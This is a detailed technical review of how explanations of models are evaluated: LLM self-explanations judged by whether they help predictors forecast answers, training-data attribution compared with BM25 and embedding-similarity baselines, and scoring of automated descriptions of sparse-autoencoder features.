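Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" if all five predictors are wrong after reading it. Across the ten models they list, the rate ranged from 5.8% to 15.1% of cases. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let the car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. When the men and women swapped places, it swerved. These figures probably overstate how often explanations mislead, because the definition doesn't require any predictor to have been right before reading the explanation.

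### When another model writes the explanation

An explanation might help predict a model's answers because it reveals how the model decides, or because it contains sensible remarks about heart disease that would help with the prediction anyway. To separate these two effects, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The last column is the share of the original gain that remained after the replacement.

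| Explained models | Gain, own explanation | Gain, another model's | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 0.342 | 0.312 | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 0.350 | 0.332 | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 0.359 | 0.317 | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 0.302 | 0.280 | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 0.329 | 0.302 | 92% |

In every family, predictors did better with a model's own explanation than with another model's, and the differences were statistically significant. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation was based mainly on the employee's short time at the company, while Claude's mentioned low pay, a junior position, age and education. The two models gave different answers for a similar employee with more education and a longer time at the company. All five predictors predicted a model's answer correctly when they had its own explanation and incorrectly when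 they had the other model's.

Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide. The results support this, but about nine-tenths of the improvement in prediction remained when the explanation came from a model that had no information about the explained model beyond its answer. Most of the improvement is therefore poor evidence of faithfulness.

Explanations may produce some of the remaining gain by discouraging predictors from expecting changes that don't happen. When the explained model kept its original answer, predictors wrongly expected a different one 17% to 39% of the time without the explanation and 12% to 20% of the time with it. Any confident argument for the original answer might have a similar effect, whoever wrote it.

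### The predictor, the control and the ceiling

Stronger predictors got less out of the explanations, even after the adjustment for room to improve:

| Predictor | Without explanation | With explanation | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 0.34 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 0.33 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | 0.36 |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 0.24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 0.23 |

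Two studies could therefore report gains of 0.34 and 0.23 for equally good explanations because they used different predictors. The comparison between predictors isn't perfectly controlled, since the sample sizes suggest that the figures for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash cover only explanations by the three GPT-5 models, while those for the other predictors cover all 18 models. But if so, the published averages imply that the three weaker predictors had a gain of about 0.38 on the GPT-5 models' explanations, so the difference in samples doesn't explain the gap.

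The predictors, like the readers in Singh and colleagues' test, agreed better on the order of the explained models. Their agreement was 0.75 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), though models with similar scores can easily swap ranks.

Changing the control can affect the order of the models far more. In a second experiment, on the Qwen 3 family with three predictors, Mayne and colleagues also withheld the model's original answer from the control, so the predictor saw only the new record. Qwen3-0.6B, which had the lowest gain in the main experiment, now had the highest. This very small model gives almost the same answer to every record. A predictor without this information will do badly, and the original answer and the explanation together provide it. In the main experiment the control already includes the answer, so the explanation adds less.

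The results for Qwen3-0.6B also show why the test needs a simple predictor for comparison. If the model gives the same answer to 90% of the records in a dataset, and its answers to the two records in a pair are independent, then predicting that its answer never changes would be right for 82% of pairs, by the same calculation as for a single neighbour in AXE. Always predicting the more common answer would be right for 90%. The five language models used as predictors were right for 69.5% when given the explanation. Mayne and colleagues used only language models as predictors, so their study can't show how many of the other 17 models a simple rule would also predict better.

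Perfect accuracy may be impossible because a language model can give different answers to the same question. If it says yes 80% of the time, even the best predictor will be right only 80% of the time. Mayne and colleagues asked two models the same questions repeatedly and estimated that the highest possible gain was 0.78 for Qwen3-32B and 0.91 for Gemma 3 27B. The measured gains were almost equal, at 0.36 and 0.35. Dividing them by those limits gives 0.46 and 0.38, so Qwen's explanations look clearly better. Linear models and decision trees always give the same answer to the same input, so their limit is 1. Comparing their unadjusted gains with a language model's would count the language model's inconsistency as a fault in its explanations.

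The gain also depends on the choice of new record. When Mayne and colleagues allowed the two records to differ in up to three or five features instead of one, the gain for Qwen3-32B fell in both cases.

### Why other studies disagree

The 2026 studies give very different estimates of how much explanations help. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth used factual yes/no questions and follow-ups. Explanations by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 raised a weaker language model's accuracy at predicting their answers by about 31 points on average, and a stronger one's by about 15. Among 28 people who predicted GPT-4's answers, explanations raised accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%, but raised average confidence from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5.

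Some of the difference between people and language models probably comes from the scoring. The people had to guess every time, but the language models could apparently decline to answer, which lowered their overall accuracy. Without explanations, the weaker model scored 40.5% on one type of follow-up, which is below chance for a yes/no question. A predictor that answers half of the questions and gets 80% of those right has an overall accuracy of 40%, less than the 50% expected from random guessing on every question. An explanation that only made the predictor answer more often could therefore raise its score and seem to have helped it understand the model being explained.

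Hong and Roth's predictors repeated the model's original answer too often, especially when that answer was factually wrong, and explanations mostly reduced this. Mayne and colleagues' predictors made the different mistake of expecting too many changes. How much an explanation helps depends partly on the mistakes a particular predictor makes without it.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* found little difference between reasoning written before the answer and an explanation written afterwards, but Hong and Roth found a very large difference in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*. They asked three small language models questions about Wikipedia passages and had GPT-5 mini predict each model's answer to another question about the same passage. The table shows the rise in the percentage of predictions that exactly matched the model's answer.

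| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Explanation after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Most important sentence, quoted | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Most important word, quoted | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Attribution rewritten by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |

The quoted sentences and words come from a feature attribution method based on SHAP. By these figures, a SHAP-style explanation is much better than a model's own explanation when it quotes a sentence, but worse when it quotes a word. Rewriting the attribution more fluently removed most of the benefit of quoting the sentence.

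But the prompts Hong and Roth published for GPT-5 mini don't include the passage. If the passage was left out, a quoted sentence could help by giving GPT-5 mini part of the text that the next question is about. Quoting a random sentence raised accuracy for Llama by 4.5 points, so some of the benefit doesn't depend on quoting a sentence that influenced the model. The rest of the 16.9 points came from using the attribution method to choose the sentence, but the method may have picked sentences that were informative about the passage in general. When another language model, DeepSeek-R1, was the predictor, the gain from quoted sentences fell to 3.9 points, while the gain from reasoning was still 17.9 points.

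Reasoning also helped predict models that hadn't written it. Llama's reasoning raised accuracy by 24 points for predictions about Llama and by an average of 18 points for predictions about the other two models. As in Mayne and colleagues' swaps, most of the benefit wasn't specific to the explained model. The two studies' results differ on which kind of explanation works better, though. For the Qwen 3 models, explanations written for the user gave higher gains than the reasoning that preceded the answer. That reasoning averaged 722 words, compared with about 30 to 35 in the Wikipedia study, so the predictors may have struggled to find the relevant parts.

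*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studies surprising behaviour in realistic conversations, which general knowledge is less likely to predict. For example, Google's Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two misleading parameters, "max" and "min", as "a" and "b". The predictor reads the conversation and judges whether a change like this would alter the behaviour. The correct answer is yes if the change shifts the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and no if the shift is at most 15. Using rates over many attempts and leaving out changes that fall between these thresholds largely avoids the problem of inconsistent answers.

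Karvonen and colleagues gave a strong predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, tools that read the explained model's internal signals, but it did no better with any of them than when it read only the conversation. Training models to predict how changes would affect their own behaviour worked well, even on kinds of prompt that weren't in the training data. Training them to write open-ended explanations gave weaker, mixed results.

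Explanations seem to help less when the predictor already has more information, though the studies differ in too many ways to isolate one cause. The largest trustworthy rises in accuracy, of around 20 points, come from a predictor that may never have seen the passage. With one earlier answer, as in Mayne and colleagues' test, accuracy rose by 4 to 11 points. With ten earlier answers, or a full conversation and a very capable predictor, there was no reliable improvement. Giving the same predictor the same explanations along with one, three and ten earlier answers would test this directly.

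### One test for both kinds of model

The experiment with the linear model comes close to a fair comparison between model classes, but its explanations were too different. Mayne and colleagues' six tables would allow a better comparison, because simple classifiers can use them too. A researcher could train a logistic regression, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier on the heart-disease records, ask a language model about the same patients, and run the four-step test on all four models.

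The pairs of records, the predictors, and the amount the control reveals would have to be the same for every model. The researcher couldn't select pairs for being hard for one model, as ALMANACS does. Each model would also need two kinds of explanation. One would come from a method that works on all the models, such as naming the two most important features, so that differences in form couldn't affect the result. The other would be the fullest explanation available for that model: the equation, the path through the tree, the list of neighbours, or the language model's own account.

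Here are invented results for two of the models:

| Measure | Logistic regression | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without explanation | 70% | 80% |
| Accuracy with explanation | 91% | 86% |
| Highest possible accuracy | 100% | 92% |
| Normalised gain | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Gain as a share of what is possible | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Best simple predictor | 98% | 88% |

The unadjusted gains make the logistic regression's explanation look more than twice as good as the language model's. Adjusting for the language model's inconsistency halves the gap. For both models, however, a simple predictor fitted to the model's answers on other records does better than a reader with the explanation, so neither explanation is worth using if prediction is the only goal.

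The simple predictor also has to be chosen carefully. A logistic regression will be very good at predicting another logistic regression, and a tree at predicting another tree, which sets a higher standard for explanations of those models than for explanations of a language model. Running several simple predictors on every model and reporting all their scores would show how much this matters.

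## Similar training examples as explanations

In ALMANACS, a language model's answers to similar training questions predicted its next answer well. Developers also show people similar training examples as explanations. This can imply that the example resembles the input, or that it helped cause the prediction, so the model might have answered differently without it.

A nearest-neighbour classifier predicts by a vote among the training examples most similar to the input, so only those examples affect the prediction. A neural network predicts from its weights, without looking up any examples. Each training example adjusted those weights a little, and the adjustments can affect predictions about inputs that look nothing like that example.

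*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) compares two models that classified photos as dogs or fish. One was a support vector machine that behaved like a soft nearest-neighbour vote, in which closer images count for more. For a test photo of a fish, Koh and Liang estimated that nearby fish in the training data mostly helped the prediction, nearby dogs mostly hurt it, and distant images had almost no effect. The other model was Inception, a neural network. For Inception, both fish and dogs could help or hurt the prediction, and some of the most helpful training images were dogs that looked very different from the test fish. A user who asked why the network classified the photo as a fish and was shown a dog would probably think the explanation was wrong, but it may have been correct.

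### Studies with people

Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues (2020), in *How Can I Explain This to You?*, asked 455 people online which of two explanations of a neural network's prediction was better. One method showed the training examples whose signals in a late layer of the network were most similar to those of the input. Another, Grad-CAM++, draws a heat-map from a network's gradients. The table shows how often people chose each method when it was one of the two options, so 50% is average.

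| Method | Images | Tweets | Speech | Heartbeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar examples | 89.6% | 43.7% | 70.9% | 84.8% |
| LIME | 47.7% | 70.4% | – | – |
| SHAP | 33.7% | 59.9% | 34.7% | 32.8% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 50.8% | – | 48.1% | 42.0% |

People preferred similar examples by a wide margin, except on tweets, where the nearest ones could seem unrelated to the input. But preference measures plausibility, not faithfulness, and nobody checked whether the examples people liked had affected the prediction.

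In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 lay participants to decide whether a neural network had labelled photos correctly. Participants saw each photo with the network's label and confidence, and some also saw either a heat-map or the three most similar training images with that label. They judged either everyday categories from the ImageNet collection or dog breeds. The researchers had subtly altered some of the photos to fool the network.

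| What people saw besides the label | ImageNet | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM heat-map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation heat-map | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heat-map made without the network | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Similar images helped with everyday objects but hurt with dogs, probably because most people can't tell a dog of the predicted breed from one of a very similar breed. But on unaltered dog photos, weighted to match how often each kind occurs, people with similar images did best, at 82.9%, compared with 81.1% for automatically accepting labels above a confidence threshold. The heat-map made without the network, which picks out the most eye-catching object, did about as well as Grad-CAM, so people probably weren't learning much about the network from the heat-maps.

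The researchers looked up these similar images after the prediction, and only among images with the predicted label, so the images hadn't produced the label. In *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022) tested a real nearest-neighbour classifier, which took a vote among the 20 training images closest to the input in a neural network's embedding. Some participants saw up to five of the neighbours that had voted for the winning label. Others used an ordinary network without explanations, or a classifier called CHM-Corr, which re-ranks the neighbours by matching small patches and shows people the matches.

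| Classifier and explanation | ImageNet | Birds | Wrong bird labels rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, none | 81.6% | 65.5% | 41.2% |
| Nearest neighbours | 75.8% | 64.8% | 33.2% |
| CHM-Corr, matched patches | 77.2% | 69.7% | 53.5% |

The neighbours were a faithful explanation because their labels determined the prediction, but people who saw them caught fewer mistakes than people who saw no explanation. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that neighbours make a wrong label look convincing because they resemble the input whether or not the label is right. The display may have made this worse by leaving out the neighbours with other labels. If 8 of 20 neighbours belong to another species, seeing those eight would help a doubtful user judge whether the label is wrong.

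The comparison is confounded because each group saw different photos and different mistakes. It also compares the models along with their explanations, a problem a hospital also faces when choosing between a decision tree and a neural network.

### Estimating the effect of leaving an example out

Training-data attribution tries to measure causes directly. It asks how an output would change if the developer left out one training example and trained the model again. Doing this for every example would take one training run per example, which nobody can afford for a large model. An influence function estimates the answer from the finished model:

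influence of z on q = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is a training example, q is the output to explain, and L is the loss, a measure of the model's error. The gradient ∇L(z) lists how the loss on z changes as each weight changes. H, the Hessian, describes how the average training loss curves around the final weights. Multiplying ∇L(z) by the inverse of H estimates which way the weights would shift if z counted for slightly less, and multiplying the result by ∇L(q) turns that shift into a change in the error on q. Dividing by the number of training examples gives the estimated rise in error on q from leaving z out, so a positive number means that z helped.

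A small example shows how influence and similarity can differ. Suppose a model predicts taxi fares as a fixed rate times the distance, and its training data are trips of 1, 2 and 4 km that cost €2, €6 and €7. The least-squares rate is €2 per km, so the model predicts €2 for a new 1 km trip. A one-neighbour model also predicts €2, by copying the fare of the 1 km training trip. The table shows each model's prediction after one training trip is removed.

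| Trip left out | Fitted rate, retrained | Fitted rate, influence estimate | One neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km, €2 | €2.00 | €2.00 | €6.00 |
| 2 km, €6 | €1.76 | €1.81 | €2.00 |
| 4 km, €7 | €2.80 | €2.19 | €2.00 |

The one-neighbour model's prediction depends only on the most similar trip. That trip has no effect on the fitted rate because its fare already lies exactly on the line, and the least similar trip has the largest effect.

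The influence estimate is much too small for the 4 km trip because the formula extrapolates from a very slight reduction in an example's weight, and deleting one trip out of three is a large change. This matters less with millions of examples, but neural networks bring other problems. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that the formula assumes training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which it rarely does, and that the real effect of leaving out one example depends heavily on chance differences between training runs. Leaving out single examples can also miss the effect of a group. If 20 documents state the same fact, removing any one of them may change nothing.

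Another obstacle is the size of H, which has 10¹⁸ entries for a model with a billion weights. Practical methods therefore approximate H, or drop it and compare gradients directly. TracIn, for example, takes the dot product of the gradients of z and q at several points during training and adds up the results to estimate how much the training steps on z reduced the error on q.

### The cheap rivals

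Two much simpler methods, both nearest-neighbour searches, also rank training examples. BM25, a standard search-engine formula, scores a training example by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight. Embedding similarity compares the model's embeddings of the training example and the query.

BM25 doesn't use the model, so it would return the same list for a model that had never trained on any of the texts. If BM25 scores high on the test, a method can do well on it without any information about the model.

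Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, trained a language model further on sentences from Wikipedia. They chose facts that the model got wrong before this training and right afterwards, then measured how highly each method ranked the sentences that state those facts. The score is the average of 1 divided by the position of the first correct sentence, multiplied by 100, so 100 means that a correct sentence always comes first. They also tested made-up facts, for which they invented entities with several names, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity", and reworded the relations between them.

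| Method | Real facts | Made-up facts |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 77.6 | 87.7 |
| Embedding similarity | 64.3 | 99.6 |
| TracIn | 62.4 | 100.0 |

Real sentences about a fact tend to share its words, which suits BM25. The model may also have partly known many of the real facts already, which leaves only a small gradient for TracIn to detect. Neither is true of the made-up facts. Even so, TracIn's best score on real facts came from the model before its further training on these sentences. This is odd for a method meant to trace learning, and suggests that TracIn was partly measuring resemblance too.

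Both kinds of method make recognisable mistakes. In one example from *FASTTRACK* (2024), the query was about a company with over 100 million monthly visitors, and BM25's second choice was a sentence that gave the figure as 95 million. BM25 also did much worse once the researchers paraphrased the texts. TracIn missed supporting examples that worded the question differently, and the researchers think it tends to pick examples with the same missing word.

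### Stating a fact and teaching it

These tests count a sentence as correct if it states the fact, which is a kind of resemblance, but the model may have learned the fact from other sentences. *TRAK* (2023) introduced a gradient-based method of the same name and tested for this by removing each method's top choices and retraining the model. Accuracy on the facts fell by 34% without TRAK's choices, by 10% without BM25's, and by only 12% without the sentences that state the facts. TRAK was therefore much better than BM25 at finding what the model had learned from, even though it was worse at finding sentences that state the facts.

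*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) repeats this kind of test with the same number of removals for every method. The effect of removing the sentences that state the facts was again modest, and no larger than the effect of removing BM25's choices.

Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for attribution methods, tried to build a retrieval test in which the examples to be found really did cause the model's output. They planted consistent errors in the training data, for example by replacing "Italy" with "Canada" in some answers, so that an Italian cheese came from Canada. A model trained on these errors might say that an Italian businessman died in Canada, and the task is to find the altered examples behind the mistake. Llama 3.1 8B gave the altered answer to 43.6% of test questions after training on the planted errors and to 1.9% without them, so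 the errors clearly had an effect.

The table gives results for this model. Recall is the share of the correct examples that appear in a method's top 50. LESS is another method that compares gradients.

| Measure | BM25 | Embedding similarity | Gradient similarity | LESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, older test with true facts | 0.866 | 0.370 | 0.257 | 0.036 |
| Recall, planted errors | 0.313 | 0.625 | 0.626 | 0.491 |
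| True facts still right after removal | 39.3% | 40.0% | – | 29.3% |
| Planted errors remaining after removal | 27.3% | 20.2% | 1.0% | 23.0% |

In the last two rows, lower is better. On true facts, LESS found almost none of the supporting sentences, but removing its top-ranked examples damaged the model's knowledge more than removing BM25's. On planted errors, embedding similarity and gradient similarity had nearly the same recall. But when Jiao and colleagues removed each method's top ten examples per entity and retrained, a fifth of the errors survived with one method and a hundredth with the other.

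Comparing gradients does not always work well, since LESS did worse than embedding similarity in the last row. The removal tests also lack a control that removes random examples. Retraining changes some answers regardless of which examples are removed, so part of each fall may be unrelated to the specific examples removed.

### Where each kind of method wins

Retrieval works better when the user is looking for a particular kind of content. Someone who wants a source for a fact needs a document that states it, whether or not the model learned from that document. The same is true of finding unsafe material. Jiao and colleagues hid fewer than 100 unsafe conversations among 10,000 harmless ones and scored how well each method ranked the unsafe ones first, with 1 as a perfect score. With the 8B model, embedding similarity scored 0.989 and LESS 0.627. When they added safe refusals of similar requests,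 embedding similarity fell to 0.585, because the refusals resemble the unsafe conversations. The score for WildGuard, a language model trained to recognise unsafe text, fell only from 0.827 to 0.817.

Influence methods work best when the aim is to change what the model does, or when the wording reveals little. Removing 30 suspected examples chosen by LESS left the 8B model safer than removing 30 chosen by embedding similarity, on all three sets of harmful requests. This is weak evidence, because on one set, removing embedding similarity's choices seemed to raise the rate of harmful answers from 60% (with nothing removed) to 74%. Those choices were mostly unsafe examples, so the rise is probably noise from retraining.

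Gradients add less when developers choose training data to improve a model's general performance. Jiao and colleagues continued training a model with a billion weights on selected web pages and averaged its accuracy over seven tests. Partway through training, average accuracy was 46.7% with random pages, 47.5% with pages chosen by BM25 and 47.6% with pages chosen by gradient similarity, which used about eleven times as much computation.

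Sindlinger and colleagues checked what a model had learned from a group of examples before testing whether any method could find them. They trained small language models with and without all the sentences that contain a particular grammatical pattern or support a particular fact. They kept only the test items that the model trained with those sentences got right and the model trained without them got wrong. They then scored each training example by its influence on the correct sentence minus its influence on an incorrect version.

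For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten examples contained the target pattern. For reflexives such as "The boy hurt himself", the best influence method reached only 30%, while BM25 reached 100%. The correct and incorrect reflexive sentences differ by one word, "himself" or "herself", so matching that word is enough. For facts, at most 35% of the influence methods' top ten examples mentioned both halves of the fact, but BM25 had a lower share.

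Examples without the target property may still have influenced the model. "The boy hurt his knee" doesn't contain a reflexive, but it could help a model learn to match "boy" with "himself". With Wikipedia as training data, 66% of the top examples for facts mentioned only one of the two entities, such as Paris without France. A test that checks only for the target property counts all of these as wrong, even though some may have been real causes.

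### Choosing a handful of examples

Nobody can read a ranking of a million training examples, so an explanation has to consist of a few. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, score a small set as a whole. They take the gradient g of the answer to explain and approximate it by ĝ, a weighted average of the chosen examples' gradients. The score is

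10 × log₁₀(average of ‖g‖² / average of ‖g − ĝ‖²)

in decibels. Zero means that the examples do no better than approximating g by nothing at all, and a negative score means that they do worse. The table shows results for sets of ten, averaged over three language models with up to about a billion weights.

| Ten examples | Two gradient methods | BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| Most influential or most similar | −22.9 and −22.3 | 22.2 |
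| Random | −2.6 | −2.6 |
| Least influential or least similar | −0.1 and −0.1 | −1.0 |

The most influential examples did far worse than random ones, and the least influential did better. Schoenegger and Roth argue that this makes sense for explanations meant to support a prediction, since removing the least influential examples is least likely to change that prediction.

A simpler reason may be that the weights have to add up to 1, so a single example must have a weight of 1. Suppose g has a length of 1, and the chosen example's gradient points in exactly the same direction but is 15 times as long. The squared error is 14² = 196, and the score is −23. An irrelevant example with a gradient close to zero leaves an error of about 1 and scores 0. The least influential examples' score of −0.1 is therefore consistent with their explaining nothing.

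Choosing examples that also represent the rest of the top 100 raised BM25's score to as much as 30. It raised the gradient methods' scores by a few decibels, but they remained far below random.

Schoenegger and Roth say that the score measures relevance, not faithfulness. To validate it, they trained the finished model for one more step on each set of examples and checked whether its original answer became more likely. The correlation between the score and this change in likelihood was only 0.09 overall, but 0.58 among sets that scored above zero. Even this test measures only how the examples affect the finished model, which can differ from how they affected it during training.

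### What a nearest-neighbour baseline tests

A nearest-neighbour search shows how well a method can do using similarity alone. An attribution method that does worse than BM25 at finding sentences that state a fact may still be good at finding the training examples that caused a model's output. Doing better than BM25 wouldn't show that it can find those examples either.

A similarity baseline becomes informative when the test is to remove training examples and retrain the model. An evaluator can remove equal numbers of examples chosen by the attribution method, by BM25, by embedding similarity and at random, and retrain several times for each. If removing the attribution method's choices changes the output more than removing random examples, but no more than removing those chosen by BM25 or embedding similarity, similarity is enough to explain the method's success. Only a clearly larger change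 than the similarity baselines produce is evidence that the method has found causes a similarity search would miss.

Attribution methods can't be expected to beat a similarity search on every model class. For a nearest-neighbour classifier, a search with the classifier's own distance finds every training example that could have affected the vote, so the best an attribution method can do is match it. If a gradient-based method only matched the search on a language model, there would be no reason to compute the gradients.

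## Descriptions of a language model's internal features

Researchers try to explain a language model's answers and also what its internal parts respond to. As the model processes a text, each layer produces several thousand numbers, called activations, for every token. The network represents many more concepts than it has activations per token, so each activation helps represent several concepts and rarely has a clear meaning on its own.

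A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to separate the concepts. It takes the activations x from one layer and computes

z = σ(xW₁ + b₁)

x̂ = zW₂ + b₂

where σ turns small values into zeros. The list z is much longer than x, with 131,072 entries instead of 4,096 in one case. Training rewards a reconstruction x̂ close to x and penalises non-zero entries in z, so usually only tens of entries are active on any one token. Researchers call each entry a feature, although it is a pattern inside the network and not an input such as income. The matching row of W₂ is the feature's direction, which is what the feature adds to the activations.

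An autoencoder produces features without names. To label a feature, a second language model usually reads passages where the feature is most active and writes a description such as "names of cities". *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) automated this process for millions of features.

### How descriptions get their scores

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills et al., 2023) introduced the usual score for these descriptions and applied it to single units of an older model, GPT-2 XL. A language model reads the description of a unit and a text, then guesses how active the unit is on each token. The score is the correlation between these guesses and the true activity. This is a simulatability test in which the reader predicts an internal signal instead of an answer.

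| | We | flew | from | Paris | to | Tokyo | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 8 | |
| Guess from "names of cities" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.99 |
| Guess from "words about France" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.49 |

Guessing a number for every token takes a lot of compute, so many researchers use two tests that need less. In detection, a language model judges whether a passage contains anything that matches the description. In fuzzing, it is given a passage with some tokens marked and judges whether those tokens match.

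None of these tests shows that the feature affects what the model does. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) checked the descriptions from Bills et al. and found high error rates, even among those with the highest confidence. It also found that the neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind their descriptions implied.

### Copying the label of the nearest feature

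In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models to describe a feature directly from its direction. They inserted the direction into the explainer model where a word's embedding would normally go, asked what it meant, and trained the explainer to reproduce existing labels from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features. They used features from Llama 3.1 8B and held out 1,550 for testing.

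An explainer could do well at this by memorising the labels of similar features. To estimate how far that would get it, Li and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour baseline:

E(v) = label of the training feature vᵢ with the largest ⟨vᵢ, v⟩

Here v is the new feature's direction and ⟨vᵢ, v⟩ is the dot product. Suppose the training set contains "city names" at (1, 0) and "sports" at (0, 1), and the new direction is (0.8, 0.6). The dot products are 0.8 and 0.6, so the baseline copies "city names". This works only if the training directions have similar lengths. If the "sports" direction were twice as long, its dot product would be 1.2 and the baseline would copy "sports" instead.

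The table gives the main results, each with a maximum of 100. For the judge score, GPT-4.1 mini rated how similar each description was to the existing label. The simulation score is the usual correlation. The last two columns give simulation scores for two kinds of vectors unlike those in training: complete activations, which mix many features, and differences between the activations for two sentences.

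| Source of the description | Judge | Simulation | Full activations | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, trained, aligned first | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, trained, not aligned | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
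| Nearest neighbour | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained, best of five | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |
| Existing label | 100 | 43.3 | – | – |

Copying one label scores about three-quarters as high as the trained explainer on either measure. The gap is good evidence that the explainer learned something more general than a list of labels, but the explainer could still be blending several memorised labels, since the baseline copies only one.

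The judge scores are hard to interpret on their own because the comparison doesn't include a randomly chosen label. The judge gives a quarter of the marks to a description that is "mostly unrelated", so a random label would probably score above zero. The existing labels are also unreliable. When Li and colleagues inspected 100 descriptions that the judge had scored zero, only about 27% were clear mistakes by the explainer, and over 40% came from vague or wrong labels. For example, one feature was active on phrases such as "rather than". Its label mentioned technical and computational terms, while the explainer correctly described it as marking contrasts. Such label errors also explain how, in the simulation test, the trained explainer could beat the labels it had learned from.

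Qwen3-8B beat the nearest-neighbour baseline by 12 points on held-out features but lost to it by 18 on full activations, which are mixtures of features. It had apparently learned to translate the kind of vector it saw in training, and this didn't carry over to mixtures, whereas the baseline only has to find the feature that best matches the mixture. Llama 3.1 8B without any training did better than the baseline on full activations, at least when the best of its five attempts counted. The trained explainer beat the baseline by 10.8 points on full activations, but its lead over the untrained Llama was only 6.4 points.

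A trained copy of a model usually explains it better than a different model does. This advantage seems to come largely from using the same internal coordinates, which a close relative can share, though Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own internals. In the table, Llama 3 8B explains Llama 3.1 8B's features as well as a trained copy does, and features are active in nearly the same places in both models (a similarity of 94%, against 0.1% for Qwen). Training the 70B model's input layer to line up its activations with those of the model being explained raised its score on full activations from 12.6 to 33.8.

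The results for another model, Gemma 2 9B, fit this only partly. A trained copy of Gemma scored 43.5 with the judge, and a trained copy of its instruction-following version scored 57.1. Llama scored 34.5, barely above the baseline's 32.4. Skill at following instructions evidently mattered more there than an exact match.

Shared coordinates greatly reduce the labelling needed. With 0.8% of the labelled features, the Llama explainer's judge score was about 54, or 71% of its final score. The nearest-neighbour baseline scored about 32 and Qwen about 25. For a developer with few labels and no copy of the target model to train, the nearest-neighbour baseline would have been better than training Qwen.

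In another task, explainers predicted a model's answer after the researchers had replaced some of its activations with those from a different sentence. Qwen's predictions exactly matched its own altered answers 64.0% of the time, compared with 54.1% for Llama. A version of Qwen trained without seeing the new activations scored 59.9%. More than half of Qwen's lead therefore didn't depend on the new activations, and may have come from familiarity with how Qwen answers such questions.

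### Scoring without the description

A high score supports a description only if the scorer needed the description to get that score. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found that several public tests are built in a way that reveals the answers.

In Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing tests for GPT-2 small, a program can tell positive examples from negative ones by the position and number of marked tokens. The software cuts a 17-token window around the point where the feature is most active, so the peak is the ninth token in 91.3% of positive examples, and this token is nearly always marked. In negative examples, the software marks fixed positions that almost never include the ninth token. It also uses a different rule to decide how many tokens to mark, which gives negatives 3.6 marks on average and positives 1.9.

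Chen compared rules of this kind with the language models that had scored the same examples. The first three rows show balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on positives and negatives), where 0.5 is chance. The last row shows a correlation.

| Test data | Rule that ignores the description | Rule | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Accept if the centre token is marked | 0.979 | 0.838 |
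| GPT-2 small | Accept if the number of marks isn't the usual one for negatives | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Gemma 2 2B | The same rule for the number of marks | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| GPT-2 XL, from Bills et al. | Predict activity on the first five passages | 0.227 | 0.160 |

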